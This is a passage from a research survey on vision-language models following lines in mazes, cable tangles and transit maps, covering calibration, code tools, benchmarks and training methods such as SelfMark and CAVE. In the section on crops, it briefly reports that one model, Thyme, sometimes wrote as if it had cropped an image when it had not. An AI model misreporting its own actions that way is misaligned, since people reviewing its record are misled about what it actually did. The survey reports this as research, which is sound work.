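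| Test and model size | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmarks, 4B | 0.432 → 0.116 | 0.537 → 0.764 | 0.043 → −0.012 | 0.059 → 0.053 |
| Ten benchmarks, 8B | 0.402 → 0.081 | 0.561 → 0.768 | 0.079 → −0.018 | 0.084 → 0.065 |
| MM-Vet, 4B | 0.317 → 0.352 | 0.695 → 0.707 | 0.019 → −0.003 | 0.047 → 0.024 |
| MM-Vet, 8B | 0.405 → 0.344 | 0.629 → 0.627 | 0.035 → −0.011 | 0.053 → 0.010 |
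| GQA, 4B | 0.200 → 0.223 | 0.624 → 0.614 | 0.010 → −0.008 | 0.107 → 0.050 |
| GQA, 8B | 0.338 → 0.246 | 0.610 → 0.600 | 0.062 → −0.012 | 0.145 → 0.011 |

On the ten benchmarks, the ratings became far more accurate but lost their small dependence on the model's own reasoning. TGS-pair fell only slightly there, and for the smaller model the drop is within the margin of error. The negative TGS-self values are close to zero, so they are better read as no dependence than as reversed dependence.

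The results on MM-Vet and GQA are more worrying for tracing because it, like the tasks in those benchmarks, differs from the mathematical problems. AUROC hardly changed on either benchmark, so the ratings became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The larger model's TGS-pair on GQA fell from 0.145 to 0.011, which means that after training, an error in the text hardly affected its confidence.

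Yang and colleagues suggest how confidence ratings can be well calibrated without reflecting the reasoning. A model can learn how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty and report that rate. Suppose it sees 50 loose spirals and 50 tight ones, gets 90% of the loose ones and 20% of the tight ones right, and gives those percentages as its confidence. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is about 0.85, even though it checked none of its traces.

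Such ratings would still be much better than a constant 99%, because the user would know to distrust answers about the tight spirals. But all 50 tight spirals would get the same 20%, so the user could not tell which 10 answers are right.

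## What changes when a model can run code, zoom or draw on the image?

A short program can solve a clean maze exactly, and access to Python has raised several leading models' scores on BabyVision, a benchmark of simple visual puzzles, by 17 to 31 points. A tangle of identical cables is harder to solve with a program. Where two cables cross, the pixels alone do not determine which way each one continues, so the program needs a rule for choosing.

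### The tool loop

A model with tools works in a loop. It receives the image and the question, writes some reasoning, and then writes either an answer or code. A separate system runs the code on the image and adds the result to the model's context. The result can be a number, a list of coordinates, an error message or a new picture, such as an enlarged crop. The loop repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of calls. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu et al., 2025) describes a typical version, in which the code can read the original image but cannot change it, and the model can repair a program that has crashed.

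When a model zooms or draws on an image, the vision encoder processes the result as it did the original. Enlarging a crop may help because two cables that shared one visual token may now fall into different ones. Zooming may not be enough, though, since larger images hardly helped most models on the tightest spirals. Drawing could help more, since a model that colors the stretch it has already traced marks that stretch for the encoder.

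Visual Sketchpad (2024), an early system of this kind, gave models a fixed set of tools, let them sketch on the image and returned the edited picture to them. OpenAI's o3 (2025) wrote its own code to crop, flip or rotate an image, so it could build tools as needed. This is now routine. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, every model can run code and view the pictures it produces.

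### A maze as a grid of numbers

A program reads a grayscale image as a grid of brightness values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The maze below starts at the top left and ends at the top right. The darker pixels in column 3 form a wall with an opening at the bottom.

```
         1    2    3    4    5
row 1   250  248   20  251  249
row 2   252  247  150  250  252
row 3   249  251   25  248  250
row 4   251  250  249  252  247
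```

The program first marks each pixel brighter than a threshold, here 200, as free and every other pixel as wall. It then runs breadth-first search (BFS) over the free pixels, moving up, down, left or right. The only way past the wall is through row 4, so the shortest path has ten moves, for example three down, four right and three up.

The program reads the values directly, so it avoids the copying mistakes that models made on MazeBench, and a maze with a million pixels only takes more computing time. A few more lines of code can confirm that the path is correct by checking that it begins at the start, ends at the exit, moves one pixel at a time and stays on free pixels. ChatGPT-5.2's near-perfect results on VMaze-20 apparently came from a program like this.

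### Two lines that cross

The same method fails on two crossing lines of one color. In the drawing below, the letters and # signs are dark pixels. One line runs from A to D and the other from B to C.

```
A  .  .  .  B
.  #  .  #  .
.  .  #  .  .
.  #  .  #  .
C  .  .  .  D
```

A threshold separates the nine dark pixels from the background, but they form one connected region. Starting from A and allowing diagonal moves, BFS reaches B, C and D in four moves each, so the search gives no basis for choosing D. If the lines had different colors, the program could select one color first, which would largely solve the problem.

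A simple remedy is to keep going in the same direction. The path from A reaches the center moving down and to the right, so it continues to D. Going to B or C would require a 90-degree turn. But this rule assumes that lines don't turn where they meet. The same nine pixels could show one line that runs from A to the center and up to B, and another from C to the center and down to D. Berman and Deng avoided this ambiguity by telling the models that wires never turn where they cross. The choice is harder in a photograph, especially where cables cross at a shallow angle.

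### A tracer that learns which way to go

*HANDLOOM* (Viswanath, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to make this choice in photographs of cables. Its program extends a trace one point at a time, each about 12 pixels from the last. At every step, the network receives a 64 × 64 pixel square of the photograph centered on the latest point, with the three latest points drawn as a line. The program rotates the square so the trace always runs from left to right. The network then produces a heat map showing how likely each pixel is to be the next point. The program moves to the most likely pixel and repeats until it reaches the end of the cable.

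This breaks the probability of a whole trace into small steps:

P(trace) ≈ ∏ f(point *j* | three previous points, crop around point *j* − 1)

Here *f* is the network's output, and ∏ multiplies the values for all the steps. The three previous points give the direction of travel, which BFS does not use. The crop limits the network to a small part of the image, so the overall shape of the tangle matters little.

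The network learned from 30,000 simulated images and 568 hand-labeled real ones. Crossings made up 95% of the training samples, and some of the simulated cables were deliberately laid out nearly parallel.

The main test used three white laptop chargers with long white cables, all plugged into a power strip. The program had to follow one cable to its adapter and succeeded in 72 of 90 arrangements. A comparison tracer used hand-written rules that favored paths that reached an endpoint, bent little and covered much of the cable. It succeeded in 6 of 90, fewer than the 30 or so expected from picking an adapter at random.

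A vision-language model that writes a cable tracer in Python during a conversation will probably write rules like these, unless it can download or train a network. Code should therefore help more with mazes than with tangles. Even the trained tracer depends on conditions such as a plain background, no other objects in the picture and at most two cables at each crossing.

### Mazes in TIR-Bench

*TIR-Bench* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 13 tasks that seem to call for manipulating the image. The maze-solving task has multiple-choice questions about mazes from 5 × 5 to 62 × 62 cells. The symbolic reasoning task includes questions such as how many edges a complicated polygon has, and takes some of its images from the study that introduced BlindTest. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the ability to run code. For GPT-4.1, the second figure is its accuracy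 with PyVision, a system that lets the model write Python.

| Model | Maze | Symbolic reasoning | All 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2 → 42.5 | 34.0 → 66.0 | 26.9 → 46.0 |
| o4-mini | 13.3 → 34.2 | 12.0 → 58.0 | 21.2 → 37.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.5 → 15.8 | 12.0 → 54.0 | 18.8 → 31.8 |
| Random guessing | 13.3 | 14.0 | 13.5 |

Without code, o4-mini did no better on the mazes than random guessing. With code, it solved 41 of 120 (34.2%), and o3 solved 51 (42.5%). Both models improved, but these are poor scores for a problem that breadth-first search solves exactly. PyVision gained 42 points on symbolic reasoning but nothing on mazes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model without tools, scored 35.0% on the mazes, slightly more than o4-mini with code.

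The scores do not show what went wrong. A model might never run a search, choose a bad threshold, put the start in the wrong place, or find a correct path but misread the answer options. On a separate task with rotated images, most models did better when the prompt told them to test every angle among the answer options, which suggests that they were not making the best use of the tool without that instruction.

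In one attempt at a jigsaw puzzle, o3 spent about 55 rounds comparing pieces by looking at them and made no progress. It then wrote a program to compare the edges of the pieces, revised it, and found the solution after trying more than 36,000 arrangements. Li and colleagues conclude that only perception through code is reliable. One success is weak evidence for that, since o3 with code still scored only 16.4% on the jigsaw task.

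### Scores with and without Python in 2026

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the April 2026 model card for one of the company's open models, gives BabyVision scores for five models both ways.

| Model | Without Python (%) | With Python (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7 | 80.2 | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 38.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.6 | 68.3 | 16.7 |
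| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 | 4.0 |

Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 differ by only 3 points without Python and by 28 with it. Seeing well and using code well are apparently separate skills, and most of the improvement from K2.5 to K2.6 was in using code. GPT-5.4 also gained almost twice as much from Python as Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini scored slightly higher without it.

Python accounts for only part of the jump in Claude's scores between Opus 4.6 without Python and Opus 4.8 with it (81.2%). It raised Opus 4.6 to 38.4%, so the other 43 points came from changes in the model, perhaps including a better ability to write and use code.

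It is unclear how much of this gain comes from better line tracing. GPT-5.4 answered about 118 more questions correctly, but only 83 questions in BabyVision involve visual tracking. At least 35 of the extra correct answers must therefore be in other categories, and in principle all of them could be.

Kimi's table from July reports two other visual tests with and without Python. ZeroBench is a set of very hard visual questions, and a model gets a question right if any of its five tries is correct. With Python, Claude Fable 5 went from 23% to 46%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 17% to 35% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 17% to 34%. On CharXiv, which asks about charts in scientific papers, the same models started at 80% or more and gained 4.5 to 9.4 points. Python still makes a large difference to the strongest models on that list when the images are hard enough.

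### When the program works out the answer

A model can use code to get a better view of an image, for example by enlarging a crop, and then answer by looking. It can also write a program that computes the answer, as in the maze example. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CwI-Bench, a benchmark that isolates the second use. Its questions ask for exact quantities that nobody could judge by eye, such as how far part of a photograph has been shifted, in pixels.

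GPT-5.6-luna scored below 30% when it could reason only in text and 43.0% with Python. The open model Qwen3.5-27B rose from 9% to 33%. The models could often name the right procedure but could not carry it out in words, much as on the tight spirals.

Code seems to help only when the model can run it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment on long reasoning problems, apparently without images. Two models first completed a step with the help of a program. The researchers then left the working program and its output in the conversation but told the models they could no longer run code. Accuracy was then at most 0.4%, close to chance, and did not improve when the models revised their answers.

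With Python alone, GPT-5.6-luna still got more than half of CwI-Bench wrong. Yang, Wu and colleagues had the models study their own failed programs on practice questions with known answers, test fixes, and write down what worked as short instructions. With these instructions in the prompt, GPT-5.6-luna reached 66.6% and Qwen3.5-27B 55.9%. The instructions also helped a model from another family, raising gemma-4-26B from 27.7% to 45.0%. Nobody appears to have tried this on cables, but such instructions could include rules for handling crossings.

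### Crops that do not support the answer

Gains are often smaller when the tool only provides a closer look. In CodeV, Hou and colleagues examined open models with 7 billion parameters on V\*, a test of finding small objects in large photographs. For each correct answer, they used GPT-4o to check whether any of the model's crops showed an object the question was about. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. A third model, Thyme, used visual tools in fewer than 10% of its runs and sometimes wrote as if it had cropped the image when it had not.

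A model can crop an irrelevant part of the image and still answer correctly, because it has also seen the full image and may have guessed from the answer options. But anyone who reads the record would think the crop supported the answer.

The researchers then trained a model, also called CodeV, with rewards for both correct answers and useful tool results. On V\*, CodeV and DeepEyes each answered 84.8% of questions correctly, but CodeV gave a correct answer with a relevant crop on 68.0% of all questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes. On a test with much larger images, CodeV answered 71.3% of questions correctly, but gave a correct answer with a relevant crop on only 13.3% of all questions.

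Even a relevant crop may have no influence on the answer. When the researchers replaced every tool result with noise, a blank image or an unrelated crop, or removed it, Pixel-Reasoner changed its final answer in 1% to 4% of cases, DeepEyes in 5% to 6% and CodeV in 8% to 10%. CodeV's written reasoning changed in about 80% to 90% of cases, but it usually still led to the same answer.

The paper also reports scores on "VLMBlinds", which is evidently BlindTest, the benchmark that includes the subway maps. CodeV scored 46.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, scored 43.9% without tools, higher than DeepEyes (41.2%) and Thyme (38.6%). Learning to crop for visual search did little to help the models with simple lines and shapes.

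Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, measured the effect of single crops. They stopped a model before and after a crop and read off the probabilities it gave to the answer options. The margin *g* is the probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong one. They then repeated the step with a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. The difference is the visual evidence gain (VEG):

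VEG = *g* after the requested crop − *g* after the irrelevant crop

| Model | Rise in *g*, requested crop | Rise in *g*, irrelevant crop | VEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

DeepEyes moved toward the right answer almost as much after an irrelevant crop as after the one it had requested, so most of the effect came from making the tool call rather than from the image it returned. Qwen3-VL-8B did use what it saw, but in runs that ended with a wrong answer, its average VEG was −0.20, meaning that the crops it chose tended to push it away from the right option. A model that zooms in on the wrong cable could be misled in the same way.

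All of these are small open models that search for objects, and the results may not hold for the best commercial models or for programs that compute a path.

### More inspection, similar results

VIALS-AA covers much stronger models, but it doesn't test line tracing directly. Its 161 questions are about scientific images, such as photographs of gels that separate proteins by weight. Each model answers every question three times and gets credit only if all three answers are correct. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%.

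Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. Artificial Analysis also reports that more intelligent models tend to call fewer tools, possibly because weaker models need more steps to reach the same result. Every model had the same tools and there is no comparison without them, so these results don't show whether inspecting the image helps.

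One published example shows three models estimating the molecular weight of a faint protein spot. The correct range was 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa). GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once, looked at it and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns to measure the scale and calculate the weight, and was also right. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed 20 images, many with grids and guide lines it had drawn, and answered 50–70 kDa. It seems to have measured the printed label and its arrow instead of the spot, a mistake that more measurements of the label and arrow could not correct. Similarly, if a model tracing a cable moves onto a neighboring one, measuring more points along the wrong cable will not correct the error.

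### Can a model check its own path?

Most of these studies measured answers and tool use, not stated confidence. ChatGPT-5.2 failed too rarely on VMaze-20 to show whether it would detect a bad result. Tools clearly add a result that someone can test, and for mazes the test is strong, though only as reliable as the threshold.

Suppose the program had used a threshold of 128 on the small maze above. The pixel with brightness 150 in row 2 belongs to the wall but is faint, as a thin wall in a blurred image might be, so the program would count it as free. BFS would then go straight through it and return a path of six moves: one down, four right and one up. This path would pass every check, because the checks use the same division into wall and free space. The model could then truthfully report that a program had found and confirmed the shortest path, even though the path crosses a wall. A threshold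 that is too high can cause the opposite error by turning a shadow into a wall, so that the program finds no route.

Better checks use the original image. The darkest pixel on the correct path has a brightness of 247. On the false path it is 150, which is a reason to look again. The program could also try several thresholds, since it should not be highly confident in an answer that changes so much with an arbitrary setting. In this maze, any threshold from 150 to 246 gives ten moves, and any from 25 to 149 gives six.

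Crossing lines are harder to check than mazes. In the drawing with two lines, the incorrect path from A to B uses only dark pixels, moves one pixel at a time and finishes at the end of a line, just as the correct path to D does. Tests for these properties therefore cannot detect a switch from one line to the other. They show that a path is possible, which is enough in a maze, but only one of the possible paths follows the right line. Tracing backward may help. A trace from B that goes straight through the crossing ends at C, not A, which exposes the error if straight crossings are a safe assumption.

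A specialized tracer can also provide a warning that its trace may be wrong. If two ways out of a crossing look equally good, HANDLOOM's heat map should show two bright areas, but the 2023 program took only the brightest pixel. Viswanath and colleagues suggest that a future version could generate several likely traces and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. If such a program gave a vision-language model only the name of the final adapter, the model would not receive that information.

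Yang, Wu and colleagues found programs that ran without an error message but returned wrong numbers, for example because of unsigned arithmetic. Images usually store brightness in a format without negative numbers, so 20 − 30 gives 246 instead of −10. A program that looks for edges by subtracting neighboring pixels would then find a strong edge where brightness hardly changes.

Models can notice a tool result that is plainly wrong. When Wang and colleagues returned random crops throughout a run, Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models often wrote that the image did not match their request and asked again. Many kept asking until they ran out of calls, and Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V\* fell from 91.1% to 30.4%. A six-move path through a faint wall looks like a normal result, so a model would be much less likely to question it.

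The number of tool calls is also a poor sign of a model's uncertainty. In normal runs on V\*, Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when it already favored the right answer by a margin of more than 0.95.

Repeating the whole task can reveal some errors. On VIALS-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi got only 45% right all three times, compared with 63% for Astra. Kimi was therefore right in some runs and wrong in others on about 30% of the questions, and a user who compared the runs would see those disagreements. Agreement between runs is less informative, because models on the spiral test often gave the same wrong order twice, and a program that reuses a bad threshold will return the same wrong path every time.

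The notes that models wrote for CwI-Bench include a more direct check. Each note names an intermediate result to display as an image and describes how that image looks when the program has silently failed. For a maze, the image could be the black-and-white map of walls and free space. The gap in row 2 would be easy to see if the map were shown beside the original picture.

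## Can a model be trained to follow lines without outside tools?

Training can help a vision-language model follow lines better, but telling it only whether its answers are right often teaches it very little. The best results come from SelfMark, a method from November 2026 that also teaches the model where the line runs. With SelfMark, a small open model improved from chance to 50% on tangles of three to five curves, and a newer one reached 82%. The test drawings came from the same generator as the training drawings, so these scores don't show how well either model would do on a photograph of cables.

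### Learning from right and wrong answers

Developers often train reasoning models with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer earns the usual reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers with a positive advantage more likely:

advantage = reward for this answer − average reward in the group

If all the answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Training also reinforces lucky guesses, even though the model did not trace anything. If a blind guess has a 15% chance of being right, a group of eight guesses contains at least one right answer about 73% of the time.

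For BabyVision, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with GRPO, and the model improved overall but not on visual tracking. Its accuracy fell from 12.3% to 3.5% on Connect the Lines and from 20.0% to 15.0% on mazes, but rose from 5.6% to 13.9% on metro maps. Each change amounts to one or two questions, so none is clear evidence of a gain or a loss.

Training did improve accuracy on similar material, including puzzles that the researchers had collected in the same way but kept out of training. However, the 1,400 training puzzles were easier than the benchmark. Before training, the model solved 34.2% of them, compared with 13.1% of the benchmark.

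### SelfMark: marking the line inside the model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe SelfMark in *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs*. A typical question in their line-tracing test is "Which node is connected to node J?", where the nodes are lettered boxes at the edge of the drawing. The model answers in three steps.

1. **Locate.** The model reads the image, which it represents as a grid of 32 × 32 visual tokens, and the question. It then writes a special token that means "mark a line". This adds a placeholder for every visual token, and the language model processes all the placeholders in a single pass. Because they come after the question, they can take into account which curve it asks about. A small network turns each result into 16 estimates of whether the curve covers a particular part of that patch.
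2. **Mark.** A separate network, the editor, turns these estimates into mark features, one vector for each patch. The editor never receives the image. In training, the researchers draw the correct curve in red on a blank canvas, run the canvas through the model's own vision encoder, and train the editor to reproduce the resulting vectors.
3. **Read.** The model receives the original visual tokens, the question and the mark features, and writes its answer.

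The mark features resemble what the encoder would have produced if someone had traced the curve in red, but the model draws no picture when in use. They are roughly comparable to the raised activity in a monkey's visual cortex, except that SelfMark estimates the position of the whole curve at once.

### Results on Tangled Lines

Liu and colleagues built a test, Tangled Lines, in which three to five smooth curves join pairs of boxes. They generated 30,000 drawings for training and 600 for testing. With *k* curves there are 2*k* boxes, so a random guess among the other boxes has a 1 in 2*k* − 1 chance of being right. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in percent.

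| Training | 3 curves | 4 curves | 5 curves | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 20.0 | 14.3 | 11.1 | 15.0 |
| None | 21.7 | 14.5 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| Answers only | 20.9 | 11.7 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| KLAL | 53.3 | 37.5 | 25.7 | 38.4 |
| SelfMark | 64.9 | 48.0 | 39.6 | 50.3 |

After training on the answers to 30,000 drawings, the model still performed at chance. KLAL, an earlier method by Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, trains a model to direct its attention to the relevant visual tokens. A version that Liu and colleagues rebuilt for this test also gave a large gain. Both successful methods add information about where to look, which the answers alone do not provide.

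A stronger model may need less of this help. Qwen3.5-9B reached 71.8% when trained on answers only and 82.2% with SelfMark. Liu and colleagues do not give its score before training, so it is unclear how much of the 71.8% came from training on answers.

SelfMark is also fast, taking 0.9 seconds per question on Tangled Lines with the smaller model. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which had no training on these drawings, reasoned in text for 27 seconds and scored 15.7%.

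### How much do the marks contribute?

To find out, Liu and colleagues changed the marks at test time and retrained the smaller model in other ways.

| Version | Tangled Lines (%) |
|---|---|
| Normal SelfMark | 50.3 |
| Marks removed at test time | 13.0 |
| Marks mirrored left to right | 17.4 |
| Correct marks supplied | 99.8 |
| Retrained to locate the line, but without marks | 46.0 |
| Retrained without the red-line target for the editor | 15.0 |

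Removing the marks brings accuracy back to about the level of the answers-only model, so the trained model depends on them. But this does not prove that a model needs marks to trace a line, because the version retrained without marks still learned where the line runs and scored 46.0% from the image and question alone. Learning to locate the line can therefore account for about 32 of SelfMark's 36 extra points over answers-only training, and the marks add only about four more.

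The marks mattered more for planning a route around holes on a grid, where SelfMark scored 92.9% and the version without marks scored 72.6%. The form of the marks also matters. When the editor had no red-line target and learned only from the answers, line tracing stayed at chance. Giving that version the correct line positions did not help, so the model had not learned to read its marks.

When given correct marks, SelfMark missed about one drawing in 600. That task is much easier, because the marks already show the whole route and the model only has to name the box at its end. Nearly all of the remaining error therefore comes from the locate step. Liu and colleagues illustrate one failure in which the predicted line changes curves at a crossing. The model still switches paths, but the switches are now visible on a map of the image.

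The researchers never changed the vision encoder during training, so the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL must have supplied enough information to locate the right curve in many drawings, even though the ordinary model answered at chance. For these drawings at least, part of the failure lay in how the language model used that information. The results do not show whether the remaining errors come from the encoder or the language model.

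Every test drawing has a new layout, so SelfMark has done more than memorize drawings. But the researchers did not test line tracing on other kinds of images, such as wiring diagrams or photographs.

### A test set that repeats the training set

Liu and colleagues made Tangled Lines because the existing line-tracing set, published with KLAL, had problems. In that set, a model must say whether two boxes are joined by one of two or three jagged curves. Of the 210 test images, 206 show a graph from the training set with the same pairs of boxes joined and only the bends of the curves changed. Of the 1,048 test questions, 707 also appear in the training set with the same answer.

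A model could therefore be right about 84% of the time without using the curves, by memorizing those 707 answers and guessing the rest. A test with new images can still repeat memorized answers, because the answers depend on which boxes are joined.

The overlap does not fully explain the high scores. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 96.9% on the original split and 95.4% when Liu and colleagues divided the data so that no graph appeared in both parts. The set is too easy to compare methods once a model has trained on it. SelfMark, for example, scored 96.3% with its marks and 96.2% without them.

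The baseline was also too weak. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki reported 53.8% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model and 62.2% with KLAL, but a better-trained baseline beats both by more than 30 points. KLAL's result on Tangled Lines is better evidence that the method works, since the same training without its attention signal scored only 13.5% there.

### Partial credit on transit maps

Developers can also reward a model for getting part of an answer right. *RewardMap* (Feng, Tuo and colleagues, 2025) does this for ReasonMap, the transit-map benchmark. A route with one wrong transfer still earns credit for the correct stations and line names. Training starts with yes-or-no questions, then moves on to counting and then to route planning, so the model earns some rewards from the beginning.

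The table gives accuracy in percent, with harder questions counting for more. The long questions also ask about the stops along the way.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Short questions | Long questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Plain reinforcement learning on routes | 26.2 | 26.0 |
| The same, with the easier questions mixed in | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| RewardMap | 31.5 | 31.8 |

Plain rewards for correct answers account for most of the gain here, unlike on Tangled Lines. This may be partly because a model can answer these questions without following a line closely. *REASONMAP* counts a route as correct if it has the right start and end, uses real lines, names stations that are on those lines, and connects at each transfer. The stops in between count only toward a separate quality score. Models also did better when given the map's lines and stations as text instead of an image, so a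 large part of the difficulty is reading the map.

The test questions cover 11 of the benchmark's 30 cities. If the training maps all came from the other 19, the gain extends to new maps. There is also some evidence that the training helps with other kinds of image. The trained model's average on six other benchmarks rose from 68.8% to 72.3%, and its accuracy on one set of maze-navigation questions rose from 19.6% to 57.2%. Part of the maze gain may come from giving answers in the required format, which the training also rewarded.

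### CAVE and TRACER-Bench

Guo, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *CAVE*, reward individual steps of the model's reasoning. Their model can zoom in on parts of the image, so it is not free of tools, but the training method is relevant because it gives credit before the final answer. A step earns credit in three ways:

- **Belief update:** the correct answer becomes more probable to the model after the step than before it.
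- **Evidence:** a written fact that the answer depends on, such as where a path goes next, becomes more probable.
- **Focus:** a zoom leads to progress and has a suitable size, with larger crops when the model is less certain.

The same paper introduces TRACER-Bench, whose 980 questions include 245 on line tracing. In the line-tracing questions, the model follows a curve from a letter to a number, past other curves that may cross it or run beside it. Guessing would be right 16.2% of the time, and people scored 100%. CAVE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 22.9% to 31.4%, or about 21 more correct answers. On Berman and Deng's wiring diagrams, accuracy rose from 17.6% to 23.8%.

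These gains are modest. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model of similar size, scored 35.9% on the same line-tracing questions without this training. CAVE's improvement from 7.8% to 14.3% on BabyVision's tracking questions is about five more correct answers.

Crediting individual steps seems to help. With rewards only for correct final answers, the model scored 31.2% on the three artificial tasks in TRACER-Bench, barely above the 30.3% it scored before reinforcement learning. With the full method, it scored 36.9%.

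The training drawings came from the same four families of puzzles as the benchmark, but with different layouts. When Guo and colleagues left the three artificial families out of training, the model still reached 34.8% on them, so about two thirds of the gain carried over from other material. They do not report a separate result for line tracing.

The comparison with commercial models is less reliable than the comparison of Qwen2.5-VL before and after training. Wizwand's leaderboard evidently took its combined scores from this paper, which reports that GPT-5.2 scored 58.4% on TRACER-Bench's line tracing and 52.9% on the wiring diagrams, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.5% and 46.4%. But the paper's BabyVision scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro are identical in all four categories to those Chen and colleagues published for the preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The paper also gives the accuracy expected from guessing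 on the wiring diagrams as 4%, while Berman and Deng give 14.29%. These problems do not affect the Qwen2.5-VL comparison.

### Answering with a picture

A model could also trace a line by drawing it. On BabyVision-Gen, the 280-question version of BabyVision for image generators, Nano Banana Pro solved 18.3% of all questions, GPT-Image-1.5 solved 9.8% and Qwen-Image-Edit solved 4.8%. All three did worse on the tracking questions, scoring 6.7%, 2.4% and 0% respectively.

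All the successes in tracking came from metro maps and from filling in letters and numbers. The zeros on mazes and Connect the Lines were probably not caused by scoring errors, because the separate model that judged the pictures agreed with human experts in 96.1% of cases on Nano Banana Pro's output.

Chen and colleagues also show examples from the video generator Sora 2, which draws trajectories along paths but makes visible mistakes. They give no score for video. These systems had no special training for the task, so the results show only that being able to draw is not enough to trace a line correctly. SelfMark's locate step also produces something like a drawing, but it learned from 30,000 examples of the correct line.

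### Hidden visual tokens

Other methods let a model reason partly in hidden tokens, which are vectors that it feeds back to itself without turning them into words. Developers train the model to encode visual information in these tokens, such as a compressed version of a helpful sketch. In principle, a hidden token could preserve the path of a curve that is hard to describe in words.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, tested whether current models use their hidden tokens. They replaced every hidden token in a model called Monet with the same fixed vector. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3% on V\*, the test of finding small objects, and fell from 71.1% to 70.1% on a test with larger images.

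The researchers also tested Mirage, a model trained to plan routes around holes on a grid. Replacing its hidden tokens with random noise lowered its accuracy only from 77.0% to 76.2%. Setting the tokens close to zero lowered it to 35.5%, but the model had started repeating itself, so this drop does not show that the tokens held useful information.

Hidden tokens were also very similar from one image to the next. Li and colleagues gave Monet its hidden tokens without the image and asked it 30 questions about what the tokens should have recorded. It did worse than models guessing from the text of the questions.

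None of these tests involves following a drawn line, and Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. SelfMark's marks differ because they have a fixed place on the image and a clear training target. Removing them causes a sharp drop, which is good evidence that the model uses them.

### Confidence after training

None of these studies appears to compare the trained model's stated confidence with its accuracy. SelfMark could flag uncertainty, because its locate step estimates how likely the line is to cover each small part of the image. At a confusing crossing, two exits might both get values near 0.5. But the program rounds the estimates for lines to 0 or 1 before the editor turns them into marks, so a doubtful stretch at 0.51 looks the same as a clear one at 0.99 when the model writes its answer.

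CAVE also measures the model's uncertainty, but only to calculate rewards during training, when the correct answer is already known. It doesn't give users a confidence rating. None of the three methods, SelfMark, RewardMap and CAVE, rewards the model for declining to answer.

With SelfMark, a user can at least lay the predicted line over the original image and look for a crossing where it changes curves.
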